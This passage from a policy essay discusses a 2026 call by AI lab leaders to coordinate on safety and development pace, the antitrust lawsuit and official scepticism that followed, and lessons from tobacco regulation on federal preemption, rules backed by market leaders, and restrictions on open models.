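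On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. He asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow some of the talks on this coordination. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, publicly supported his proposals the same day. Within a week four subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued. The subscribers accept that a company may slow down alone, but say a collective slowdown would give customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The suit also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

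Friendly replies to an essay are weak evidence of an illegal agreement. However, OpenAI's policy chief said that week that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has said the companies don't need to wait for an exemption before they begin.

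Officials have been hostile to an exemption. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out rivals (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The head of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust shield at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

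They have some historical grounds. The cigarette companies' 1953 agreement not to compete on safety claims weakened any incentive to make safer cigarettes. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would endanger the public.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered questions for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are also rewriting their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

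Sharing test methods is probably safer than agreeing to develop more slowly. Voluntary restraint will therefore mostly mean one company acting alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model. A law could set the pace for every large developer without any agreement between them. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for such a law, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes limits on pace among five principles for legislation.

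### Don't preempt state laws without an equal federal rule

The first federal warning on American cigarette packs, in 1966, was a single line saying that smoking may be hazardous. According to Bommasani and colleagues, tobacco companies had lobbied for it and opposed a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on packs. The weak federal rule then preempted stronger state ones. The 2009 tobacco law did not preempt state sales bans, so two states could ban menthol sales while the federal ban stalled.

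The White House's plan for AI would override state laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress could instead keep each state duty in force until an equal federal duty takes effect. If the federal rule stalled in review, as the menthol rule did, the state law would still apply.

Companies could reply that this would leave them under several sets of rules for years, and that lawyers would argue over what counts as equal. For example, it is hard to compare a programme of federal tests with Illinois's annual audits. Congress could settle much of this by listing the state provisions that each federal duty replaces. The burden is also smaller than talk of 50 different laws suggests, because the California and New York laws are now very similar.

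### Examine rules that market leaders support

Philip Morris backed the 2009 tobacco law, which helped protect its lead over smaller rivals. Legislators can check an AI bill for similar effects, starting with its cost to small companies. If compulsory tests cost $20 million per model, testing one model would cost a developer that earns $20 billion 0.1% of its revenue, and one that earns $100 million 20%. Legislators should also ask whether the bill exempts products already on sale, and whether it bans something that only the leading companies' rivals do.

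Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei wants to slow a race his company is winning. In a post on X archived by The Code, Amodei responds to such suspicions by saying that Anthropic's proposals burden the leading companies and spare smaller ones. The revenue threshold in SB 53 supports his claim.

Officials can be too suspicious of rules that large companies support. If they discount all such rules, companies gain nothing by supporting a good one, and opponents can dismiss a bill by naming its backers. Examining what a rule would do is more useful than looking at who supports it.

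Revenue thresholds don't settle the argument over open models. Some developers let anyone download and run their models, which they then cannot recall. A law requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would therefore end this practice for the most capable models, and companies that sell access to theirs would face less low-priced competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of using safety to limit competition, and compares this to drug makers designing approval rules that keep out generic medicines. The restriction might still be right, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. Legislators should base that decision on tests by people who don't work for the companies that would gain from the restriction.
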